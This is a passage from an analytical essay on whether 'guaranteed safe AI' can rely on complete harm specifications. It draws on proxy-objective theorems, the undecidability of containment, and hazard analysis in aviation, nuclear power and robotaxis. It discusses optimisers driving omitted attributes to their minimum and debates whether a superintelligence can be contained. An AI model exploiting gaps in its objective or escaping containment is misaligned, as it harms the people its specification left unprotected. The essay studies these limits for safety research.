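Substituting g = 1,000 − h makes the cost 80,000 − 75h. Each megawatt-hour of hydro saves £75, so the controller uses all 600 and empties the reservoir, at a total cost of £35,000. This meets demand and breaks no listed limit. But suppose the engineers wanted to keep 300 megawatt-hours in reserve to restart the grid after a blackout, and forgot to specify this. With the extra limit h ≤ 300, the controller would have kept that reserve, at a total cost of £57,500.

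The controller empties the reservoir only because water replaces something more expensive. If hydro cost £100 per megawatt-hour, the controller would use the minimum of 200, and the reservoir would stay two-thirds full. A quantity that does not affect the cost, such as the colour of the dam, would not change. So Russell was right to write "often" rather than "always".

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether optimising one variable pushes others to unusual values. Maximising it probably does, but this is less obvious if the system only has to bring the variable to some plausible value. As the title indicates, though, an AI may be dangerous even when it only tries to make a result more certain. A controller that has to make a stable frequency as certain as possible can always gain a little by hoarding more water, fuel and spare plant. If it only has to keep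 the probability of failure below 1 in 10,000, it can stop once it gets there.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of Russell's claim. In their model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. Limited resources restrict how much of these attributes the world can contain at once, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that rises with only some of the attributes, and the robot improves the proxy as far as it can. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy and score higher, so it would not have finished optimising.

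This need not be a disaster, because the lowest value may be tolerable. In one of the paper's examples, a website's designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four quantities can add to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue plus engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of about 14.1.

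Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be compact (closed and bounded) for every u. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes.

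The reservoir does not meet the second condition. Its water level cannot fall below empty, so the loss is at most the harm an empty reservoir would do to the country. The company's agent can affect things with more room to decline, such as its customers' savings or the stability of a market. Owners of more capable systems should take the theorem more seriously.

The theorem concerns incomplete objectives, however, whereas a safety specification in GS AI is mostly a list of constraints. A constraint on an attribute raises its lowest possible value. If the engineers require 300 megawatt-hours in reserve, the controller will leave exactly 300, for the same reason it previously left none. Listing a harm therefore limits the loss, but the optimiser uses up any margin above the limit, so the engineers have to set the limit correctly. An attribute in neither the objective nor the constraints has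 no such protection, and the theorem's logic applies whenever that attribute competes for resources with something in the objective. A controller with no cost to minimise would not be driven to empty the reservoir or to preserve it, but in practice somebody will want it to minimise the cost of electricity.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy would be a real gain. But the set of omitted attributes is large and unknown, and the remedy fails even on this small grid, because the gas plant cannot meet demand without water from the reservoir. Alternatively, people could keep revising the objective so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at that moment. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Operators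 can watch a reservoir drain over several hours, but they may not keep up with an agent that works much faster than they do.

### Whether a specification can capture harm completely

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims a more sweeping result, that no specification can capture harm completely. The argument uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If one grid state in ten is harmful, the question of whether a randomly chosen state is harmful has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that disappears once somebody knows how the specification classifies the state. Let O be the true classification, H(O) its entropy and I the information in the specification. Young's theorem is that

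I(O; I) < H(O)

whenever the truth about harm is external to the specification. The proof sketch has two steps. Because O is external, it contains information that is absent from I. If the two sides were equal, I would determine O completely, which contradicts the first step.

The first step is the weak one. A document can fully describe a fact that lies outside it. For example, whether the frequency has fallen below 49.2 hertz depends on generators and cables, not on a rulebook. If that is the event of interest, the rule "below 49.2 hertz" still classifies every case correctly, and the two sides are equal. To exclude such cases, "external" would have to mean that the specification leaves something out, which would make the theorem circular. Young acknowledges that the proof relies on assumptions about formal systems and external reference that others could challenge.

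Young's idea of semantic entropy is more persuasive. People mean different things by "harm", such as physical injury, emotional distress or economic damage. If P(m) is the share of people who mean m by the word, its semantic entropy is −Σ P(m) log P(m), which is zero only if everyone means the same thing. In one of Young's examples, a medical AI has to minimise harm and can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. Even perfect predictions would not settle which choice does less harm, because people disagree about how to compare the two, and better engineering cannot remove that disagreement. Young suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones, which supports Dalrymple's switch from "Harmed" to "Injured".

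The theorem hardly affects a specification that people intend to be partial or cautious. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" safety conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Such a condition may forbid many harmless states, as long as it forbids all the harmful ones. Suppose again that a tenth of all states are harmful. A cautious specification forbids all of these and an equal number of harmless states. A lax one forbids nine-tenths of the harmful states and nothing else. Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, where a lower ratio means a more dangerous system. By this measure the cautious specification, at 0.57, is more dangerous than the lax one, at 0.83, although only the lax one permits any harm. GS AI needs a specification that prevents harm, even if it doesn't capture harm completely.

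### Missing rules and missing measurements

Even a clear definition of harm needs a world model, and critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate one. A proof covers only what its model describes. For example, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their result covered errors in the program, but not the physical landing or a defective transistor.

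The critics add that biology has no complete set of rules from which a verifier could start, and that even if it did, nobody could measure the initial conditions. Predicting exactly whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating it for several years in a human body, which has roughly 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, stripped-down bacterial cell. Measurement is equally far behind. When researchers from Google and Harvard mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

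Proponents have a reasonable answer about the rules, at least in physics. Dalrymple and colleagues maintain that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and that a specification could require the system to stay within them. But they concede that even with a perfect model of physics, a verifier would not know whether a molecule is toxic. Toxicity depends on facts about human cells, which people have to infer from data while accounting for uncertainty. They also expect building and verifying models from basic physical laws to take an immense amount of computation.

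A verifier can sometimes work without a simulation, though. A weight on a frictionless spring has energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², where m is its mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from its resting point. The energy never changes, so x never exceeds √(2E/k). To use this bound, an engineer needs an upper limit on the starting energy, but not the exact starting position and speed. Engineers use related arguments to show that a power grid will settle after a disturbance. It is hard to imagine a similar quantity that would bound what a conversation can do to a person, and proponents now leave chatbots out of their claims.

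Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as a set of possible behaviours for each person, and having the verifier check the specification against all of them. Nobody then has to predict what a particular person will do. But if the set is wide enough to include everything people might do with a piece of advice, it will usually include something harmful, and the verifier will approve very little advice.

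Proponents can also try to prove a narrower claim, such as that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens. This requires no model of the human body, only a way to recognise the listed sequences. Such a proof is much more feasible, but it again depends on a list of hazards, and a newly designed pathogen would not be on it. Software presents the same difficulty. A programmer may be able to prove that a program behaves correctly on any input, but proving that it will never trigger an unknown fault in someone else's server is much harder, because that requires a model of the server, including the fault.

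### No checker for every program

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that even a perfect set of safety rules could not guarantee containment. The proof builds on the halting problem, which Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed to be unsolvable: no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose some procedure could tell, for every program, whether running it would harm people. For any program T and its input, one could write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then harms people. The new program does harm exactly when T stops, so the procedure for detecting harm would also solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no such procedure exists.

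To apply this result to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that people have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, engineers can prove things about a particular program, especially if they wrote it to be easy to check. They could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

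Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted programs but dismissed them because they think a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change would have to be free of such restrictions. They offer no proof of this, and CSER replies that the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary ones. Alfonseca and colleagues also compare containment with the "busy beaver" problem, which concerns how many symbols a simple machine can write before it stops. No general method can solve it, and in 2016 nobody had settled the behaviour of about 40 machines with only five working states. In 2024 the volunteers of the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the machines of that size with a computer-checked proof, even though the general problem remains unsolvable.

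A checker can also be useful without always giving the right answer. The halting problem does not rule out a checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety and rejects all others, including some safe ones. A grid controller might well pass such a check, particularly if it has to finish each calculation within a fixed number of steps. The company's agent would have more trouble, because it writes and installs new programs as part of its work, and each would need its own proof. CSER does not claim that AI will be predictable in practice, and it regards the unintended consequences of complex programs as a serious source of risk.

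Undecidability is an obstacle to verifying whether a program will harm humans, and it has little to do with listing harms. The proof includes a ready-made subroutine called HarmHumans, so it assumes that harm has already been defined.

### Two general replies

Proponents have two replies that apply to several of these arguments. One is that a specification can list the outcomes to avoid without listing every way they could happen. Dalrymple and colleagues want to specify outcomes in the world, so "nobody is injured" covers injuries caused in ways that nobody has imagined. This is a good answer to Byrnes where his argument concerns unforeseen actions, although the agent still has to obey the rule. It partly answers the omitted-variable argument, since a limit on deaths applies even if nobody thought to mention the reservoir, but the specification still doesn't cover an outcome that nobody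 listed. Young's argument is much weaker for outcomes that people define in the same way, such as death.

The same reply makes the modelling objection harder to answer, because more then depends on the world model. It also does not answer the undecidability proof, which already starts from a defined outcome.

The other reply is that every safety method rests on beliefs about the world that may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other means. This answers critics who use the modelling objection to recommend a rival method. It also applies to Young, who intends the theorem to cover learned preferences as well as written rules, and to the omitted-variable argument, since developers who train a model on an incomplete objective leave variables out too.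 It has less effect on Byrnes, who does not claim to have a better method. Undecidability needs a different answer, which CSER gives, because the obstacle is not a doubtful belief about the world.

But weaknesses in rival methods don't justify a guarantee. A company that reports a million tests without a failure claims less than one that reports a probability of harm below 1 in 10,000, so a false assumption weakens the first company's claim less. People can also reduce a risk without being able to put an upper limit on it. For example, the owner of the company's agent can take away its purchasing account without knowing every harm it might have done with the money.

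## Evidence from aviation and nuclear power: how hazard lists are closed and where they failed

Aviation and nuclear power are the most important cases for the argument from engineering precedent, because engineers in both industries put an upper limit on the probability of disaster, which critics think nobody can do for a general AI. The engineers don't have a complete list of hazards, so they set the limit by combining analysis with assumptions and past experience. The worst accidents show how much depended on the assumptions.

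### One in a billion

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the method for manufacturers of large passenger aircraft. They start with a functional hazard assessment, in which they go through every function of the aircraft and its systems and work out what would happen if it failed or operated at the wrong time. A thrust reverser, for example, redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. The aircraft needs more room to stop if the reverser fails to open on the runway, and the pilots may lose control if it opens in mid-air. Engineers record these as two "failure conditions", the regulators' term for such hazards, and put each into one of five classes.

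| Class | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

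A catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects it to occur during the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. The numerical standard is 1 in a billion. Engineers must also make sure that no single failure can cause such a condition, normally even if that failure is unlikely.

The figure goes back to Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that aircraft systems were responsible for 10 per cent of them. They reasoned that Concorde's systems should therefore cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. To check this directly, engineers would have had to analyse every catastrophic condition and add up the probabilities, which the officials came to regard as impractical. Instead, they assumed that there were at most 100 such conditions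 and gave each an equal share:

(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Nobody had counted the 100 conditions. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, says in its account of the equivalent European rule that the number was assumed "arbitrarily".

Suppose there are really 1,000 conditions. To keep the total at 10⁻⁷, regulators would have to lower the limit for each condition to 10⁻¹⁰. If they left it at 10⁻⁹, the total could reach 10⁻⁶, the rate of severe accidents from all causes that the British started with. For a type of aircraft whose fleet flies 100 million hours altogether, that could mean 100 accidents instead of 10. An omission can matter even more than a wrong count, because a single unlisted condition that occurs once in a million hours adds as much risk as 1,000 listed ones at their limit.

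The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft certified under them have been acceptably safe in service. It does not treat the figure of 1 in a billion as a forecast or a target for the accident rate, and it does not accept a calculated 1 in a billion if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The best evidence for the figure is therefore the service record of aircraft built to it, not the derivation, in which the 100 conditions began as an assumption about a supersonic airliner. New kinds of aircraft lack that record, but the International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the European regulator plans to apply the same limit to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas.

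Engineers keep the list manageable by classifying failures by their effect on a function, so that one entry can cover many causes. One of the FAA's examples is a system that predicts wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. The software may be very complex, but its possible failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and loss of prediction. A chatbot's failures would fit an equally short list, but "misleading information" would then include both a wrong film title and a wrong dose of medicine, and nobody could assign that entry to a single severity class.

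The FAA exempts emergency lighting and some of the equipment that helps passengers escape from probability analysis, because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine the probability of each scenario. It requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead.

Engineers also work within a stated operating envelope. They have to consider lightning, turbulence and bird strikes, but only weather as severe as certification standards require, and the definition of an external event excludes sabotage. The envelope also includes pilots, whose probability of error the FAA does not consider feasible to calculate. Engineers should allow for errors they can reasonably expect, but the analysis may treat the crew's response to a failure as successful if specialists judge that the crew will recognise the failure and can deal with it without excessive work.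 This relies on the closed-world assumption, because the calculated risk then leaves out the chance of a wrong response.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing relied on such an assumption when it certified the 737 MAX. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing therefore added a software function called MCAS, which turned the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing first designed it for the middle of the speed range and later extended it to low speeds. According to the Indonesian accident report, as quoted by AirInsight, Boeing also increased the maximum movement MCAS could command to 2.5 degrees.

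The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing had listed the hazard that MCAS might move the stabiliser when it should not, and had classed it as "major" in normal flight. After extending MCAS, Boeing had pilots re-evaluate the hazard in a simulator and kept the classification. A major condition is allowed to be 10,000 times as probable as a catastrophic one and to result from a single failure. If Boeing had classed the hazard as catastrophic, it could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor.

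The classification depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily notice the movement and correct it immediately. It also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. Pilots assessed the hazard in a simulator, but Boeing simulated only the movement, not its possible causes.

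In both crashes, false readings from an angle-of-attack sensor activated MCAS. The same readings also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and triggered messages that the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered all but the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the recorded data suggest that the crew switched off the stabiliser's motor but switched it back on shortly before the crash, while they were struggling to hold the nose up. All 157 people on board died.

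Boeing's assumption had some basis. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flying the same aircraft met the same fault, worked out that the stabiliser was moving by itself, switched off its motor and landed safely. But MCAS activated several times before they did so, and a safety analysis cannot count on every crew reaching the right diagnosis. After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive with more detail about the symptoms and the procedure, but the second crash happened four months later.

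Indonesia's investigators found that Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but that the Lion Air crew took longer (KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019, as reported in AirlineRatings, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). They concluded that the assumptions about pilots were wrong and did not fit the "major" classification. The NTSB also concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once might affect pilots. It recommended that the FAA make manufacturers of other large aircraft check similar assumptions, because FAA guidance permitted them throughout the industry.

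The hazard was on the list, but with the wrong severity. Boeing ignored the cause in order to cover every possible cause at once, which was a reasonable aim. This approach worked for National Grid's old frequency limits, which depended only on the size of a loss. On the 737 MAX, however, the false sensor reading both moved the stabiliser and set off alarms that made the movement harder for the pilots to interpret. Engineers can safely ignore the cause of a hazard only if the cause has no other effect on whether harm follows.

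This pattern seems to be general in aviation. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, the check that a system meets its safety requirements. They attribute all the failures to requirements validation, the check that the requirements deal with every hazard. On this account, engineers might well have been able to prove mathematically that MCAS met its specification, but the proof would not have prevented either crash.

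Bloomfield and Rushby make a related criticism of guaranteed safe AI. They find only three of the eight steps in it, corresponding to the world model, the safety specification and the verifier. The missing steps include hazard analysis and requirements validation, which they count among the most difficult and failure-prone parts of the process. They accept that proponents may take these steps for granted. Dalrymple and colleagues do require the world model to cover every relevant effect, which amounts to demanding complete validation. But Boeing and the FAA also intended to cover the relevant effects, and they had a known type of aircraft and decades of accident reports to work from.

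### Fukushima and the design basis

Nuclear engineers close their list of hazards by choosing the most severe events a plant must withstand. These design-basis events include faults inside the plant, such as a broken cooling pipe, and external events, such as an earthquake of a given strength. Engineers must show that the plant can reach a safe state after each event, usually even if one piece of safety equipment also fails, but they do not have to show this for anything worse.

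To estimate the remaining risk, analysts use probabilistic risk assessment, which the US Reactor Safety Study first applied on a large scale in 1975. They list the events that could start an accident and work out which safety systems would then have to operate. If event i occurs fᵢ times a year, and the safety systems fail to cope with it with probability qᵢ, the yearly frequency of damage to the reactor core is

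F = Σ fᵢqᵢ

Suppose a plant loses its connection to the grid once in 10 years and has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start 1 time in 100. If the generators fail independently, the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years. Now suppose the analysts omitted a flood that occurs once in 1,000 years, cuts the grid connection and disables both generators. Including the flood makes the frequency about 100 times higher, even if the original figures for the grid and the generators were accurate.

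Something close to this happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the history. The operator, TEPCO, originally designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, a height recorded at a nearby port after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. It raised its estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002 and to 6.1 metres in 2009. The ground around the first four reactors was 10 metres above the reference sea level. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off external power, and less than an hour later a tsunami reached a height of about 14 to 15 metres at the site. Water flooded the emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment for the four reactors, and three of their cores melted.

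In 2002, nine years before the accident, a Japanese government body warned that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the stretch off Fukushima. Geologists had also found deposits that a tsunami in 869 had left far inland. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used the government's forecast in a trial calculation and obtained a tsunami height of 15.7 metres at the site. The company's managers asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the matter further, and did not build defences against a wave of that height in the meantime. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre result on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident.

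In 2012 an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made and held that TEPCO and the authorities could have foreseen and prevented it. Japan's criminal courts later acquitted TEPCO's former executives, partly because they doubted that the government's forecast was reliable enough to require the company to shut down the plant. The commission and the courts disagreed about how strong the evidence for a hazard must be before an operator has to act on it. A method for listing hazards cannot settle that question, particularly when the operator has to pay for the precautions.

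The failure was avoidable. The Onagawa nuclear plant, further north and closer to the epicentre, was hit by a tsunami of about 13 metres. Its owner had built it almost 15 metres above sea level, and its reactors shut down safely. Onagawa's engineers had allowed a larger margin for a hazard that everybody had listed, though their own list was not obviously more complete.

### How much hazard analyses miss

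Tsunamis and false stabiliser movements were both on the hazard lists, but experts misjudged their size or severity. Studies that compare hazard lists give less reason for confidence that experts usually name the hazards in the first place.

In *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* (2006), Gregory Carter and Simon Smith examined contractors' method statements, which describe how workers will carry out a task safely, from three British building projects. They compared the hazards in the statements with those the contractors should have identified from existing knowledge. The highest identification rates were 89.9 per cent on a nuclear project, 72.8 per cent on a railway project and 66.5 per cent on a project that combined railway and general construction. At most 6.7 per cent of the statements on any project included every hazard they should have.

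Building work is less tightly controlled than aircraft design, so these rates do not carry over directly. The nuclear project did best, which is encouraging for proponents. But Carter and Smith could only count hazards that somebody already knew about, so even 89.9 per cent probably overstates the share of all hazards that were identified. The missing tenth could also contain most of the risk, as the flood does in the example of the two generators.

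In *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?*, from 2009, Nada Shebl, Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber asked two hospital teams to analyse the use of the same antibiotics with the same method, going through each step and asking how it could fail. Only 17 per cent of the failures the teams identified appeared in both analyses.

Henry Potts and colleagues compared two methods in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014). Experts ran two workshops on the same day about a clinic for patients who take blood-thinning drugs. One workshop used a version of the step-by-step method and found 72 risks. The other used structured "what if" questions and found 61. Each method found less than half of the risks that the other did. The workshops' findings also overlapped little with the risks found through staff interviews and investigations of past incidents.

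A method for counting fish in a lake gives a rough idea of how many risks both workshops missed. If two people each catch fish at random, the total is approximately the two catches multiplied together and divided by the number of fish caught by both. The workshops found 61 and 72 risks, with at most 30 in common, so the estimated total is at least 61 × 72 ÷ 30, or about 146. If 30 were in common, the workshops found 103 different risks between them, so on this estimate they missed at least 43, or nearly a third of the total. This is only an illustration, because the estimate would be too low if some risks were so obvious that both groups were bound to notice them, and too high because the workshops defined the problem slightly differently.

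Analysts have long known that a hazard list can omit scenarios. *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) suggested adding a category for all other scenarios. This makes the list complete by definition, and analysts can use past experience to estimate how often unlisted scenarios occur. But experience gives only weak bounds. By 2011 commercial reactors had operated for roughly 14,000 reactor-years. Even if no unlisted accident had happened in that time, the record could have shown only, at 95 per cent confidence, that such accidents occur less than once in about 4,700 reactor-years.

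### Why testing cannot supply the number

Testing has the same limitation, as NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that λ is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour, testers need this probability to be at most 0.05 when λ equals 10⁻⁹. That requires about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. With 1,000 copies running day and night, the test would still take about 340 years. It would also have to reproduce the conditions of real use, and any change to the software could make earlier results irrelevant.

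Butler and Finelli considered two ways round this. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the lengthening intervals between failures, but the tests would still have to run impractically long to reach such low rates. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the correct versions outvote a faulty one. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, they fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if one in 1,000 of each version's failures comes from a mistake both teams made, the two versions fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times the allowed rate. Earlier experiments had found that separately written programs tend to share mistakes, and testers would again need hundreds of millions of hours to rule out an overlap this small.

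The FAA does not rely on testing alone for complex systems either, because it accepts that engineers often cannot determine all the states of such a system, let alone test them. Manufacturers may instead follow a disciplined development process, which must be stricter when the effects of a malfunction are classified as more severe. Underrating a hazard, as Boeing did, can therefore also weaken the scrutiny that might have revealed the mistake.

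A claim of 1 in a billion therefore rests mostly on engineers' understanding of the system. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call for near-complete understanding of how a critical system works and how its designers have dealt with the hazards. They think this is impossible for systems based on machine learning, because developers arrive at the systems' behaviour by experiment and nobody can follow the inner workings in detail. They regard guaranteed safe AI as speculative for now and prefer to surround the learned component with simpler safeguards.

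### Starting from losses

Bloomfield and Rushby count both Fukushima and the 737 MAX as system failures, in which parts that may each be working as required interact in ways nobody anticipated. These failures often happen because analysts draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. Boeing, for instance, studied the stabiliser and the pilot's response to it, but left out the alarms the same fault would set off.

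Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find failures of this kind. Analysts and the people responsible for the system first agree on a short list of unacceptable losses, such as deaths or the destruction of an aircraft. The analysts then identify the states of the whole system that could lead to those losses and write a constraint to rule out each one. For example, if an unintended dive could kill people, the constraint is that the aircraft must not dive unless the pilots intend it to.

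Next, the analysts draw a diagram of control, which may include software, pilots, managers and regulators. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, continue it for too long, or stop it too soon. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might do any of these things.

For MCAS, the command is to turn the nose down, which is dangerous when the nose is not too high. A false sensor reading is one reason MCAS might give that command anyway. The analysts would also have to ask what the pilots would see and believe at that moment, a question Boeing left out of its simulator tests. None of this requires estimating how often sensors fail. However, the method is easy to apply once the cause of an accident is known, and Boeing had already listed the unwanted movement without it.

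Some evidence suggests that STPA helps with unfamiliar systems. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Jatho and colleagues applied it to a machine-learning system that monitors prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised social hazards in both. But in a direct comparison, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and the older step-by-step method, FMEA, to the same car collision-avoidance system and obtained similar results (*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, 2019). Neither study could show that STPA had found everything, because analysts cannot tell when the list of reasons is complete.

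STPA nevertheless offers proponents a better precedent than the hazard lists do. Its list of losses can be short and stable even when nobody knows all the causes. Long before the accidents, people in aviation counted crashes as losses, and those in nuclear power counted releases of radioactive material. They were wrong about how these losses could happen. This supports the view that people can close the list of kinds of harm, at least for machines whose main danger is physical.

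The rest of the method is harder to transfer to a general agent. Analysts examine a system command by command, so they need a list of commands. A grid controller's list is short, but the company's agent can send any message to anyone, and whether a message is dangerous depends on what it says and who reads it. The analysts could treat "send a message" as a single command, but that command would cover almost everything the agent might do.

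### What closure rested on

Engineers in both industries could work with an incomplete hazard list because other arrangements limited what could be missing from it. The most basic is that the machine has a fixed function. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Developers of a foundation model, a general model on which other companies build products, do not know where people will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building the products must do most of the hazard analysis. Their conclusion fits the bounded version of the argument from engineering precedent, but it does not support certifying a general agent once for all tasks.

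Aviation and nuclear power also control the conditions in which their machines operate. Trained pilots fly aircraft within the limits in a manual, and mechanics inspect parts on a schedule that the safety claim can depend on. Nuclear operators choose their sites and decide who may enter. Neither industry controls every condition, as the tsunami showed, but both keep most of the public away from the controls. Car makers use many of the same methods but have much less control over operating conditions.

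Both industries also manage change. When a manufacturer modifies a certified aircraft, the FAA expects it at least to assess how the change affects the existing safety analysis. Analysis also continues after certification. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, should accompany the system from early development until its owner takes it out of service. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced such cases in 1965. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to write theirs around the decision to release a finished model, and to argue that it is safe because tests did not reveal dangerous behaviour. In aerospace, tests are only one part of an argument that begins with the design. Change control can still fail, as it did when Boeing reassessed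 MCAS after giving it more power and reached the same wrong conclusion.

Finally, both industries learn from accidents, often slowly. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised criteria from 1970, partly because aircraft systems had become so integrated that the separate rules for each system could leave a hazard uncovered. Until then, the regulations allowed the FAA to certify an aircraft in which a hidden failure could combine with one other failure to cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers already carried out some of the necessary inspections voluntarily, and the FAA had handled new technology by setting special conditions for individual designs. But the new rule also addressed a recommendation about rudders that the NTSB had made 25 years earlier.

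Society could learn this way because each accident left regulators and engineers able to investigate it and correct the next design. After the two MAX crashes killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft and Boeing changed the software. Byrnes worries that some failures of a powerful AI would allow no second try. For those, the hazard list would have to be good enough before the first accident, and neither industry has shown it can produce such a list.

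## Evidence from self-driving cars in open traffic

Robotaxis share the road with drunk drivers, children and construction crews, whereas airlines and nuclear operators can mostly keep the public away from their machines. Robotaxi software has also learned much of its behaviour from data. The cars are therefore a fair test of whether a narrow specification of harm still works in open surroundings.

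### Where a car may drive and what it may meet there

Companies limit the conditions in which their self-driving cars operate. These limits, called the operational design domain, can include the area, types of road, speed, weather and time of day. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, offered the public driverless rides only on surface streets until November 2025. It then added freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, as Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. A company can choose where its cars go, but it has little control over what happens there, and conditions can change during a trip, such as when heavy rain floods a road.

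An older standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, deals with broken parts and programming errors. But Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a car in perfect working order can still crash because of a bad driving decision. A later standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards. It divides the situations a car may meet into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely.

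| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car waits at a red light | The car brakes too late on ice, a fault its engineers have already found |
| Unknown | Nobody tested a street parade, but the car happens to handle it well | Nobody tested a certain layout of traffic cones, and the car drives through it |

Engineers can redesign the car to handle the known unsafe situations, or exclude them from its domain. They have to search for unknown unsafe situations in simulation, on test tracks and on the road, and then argue that few enough remain. The unknown unsafe area includes unlisted hazards, like Kaplan and Garrick's category for all other scenarios, but engineers still have to estimate how much risk it contains.

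### A rule for following another car

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye wanted a specification that engineers could prove a car obeys. They aimed for one death per billion hours of driving, a figure borrowed partly from aviation. As with other life-critical software, testing alone could not realistically show that a car meets this target, because it would take about 30 billion miles of driving.

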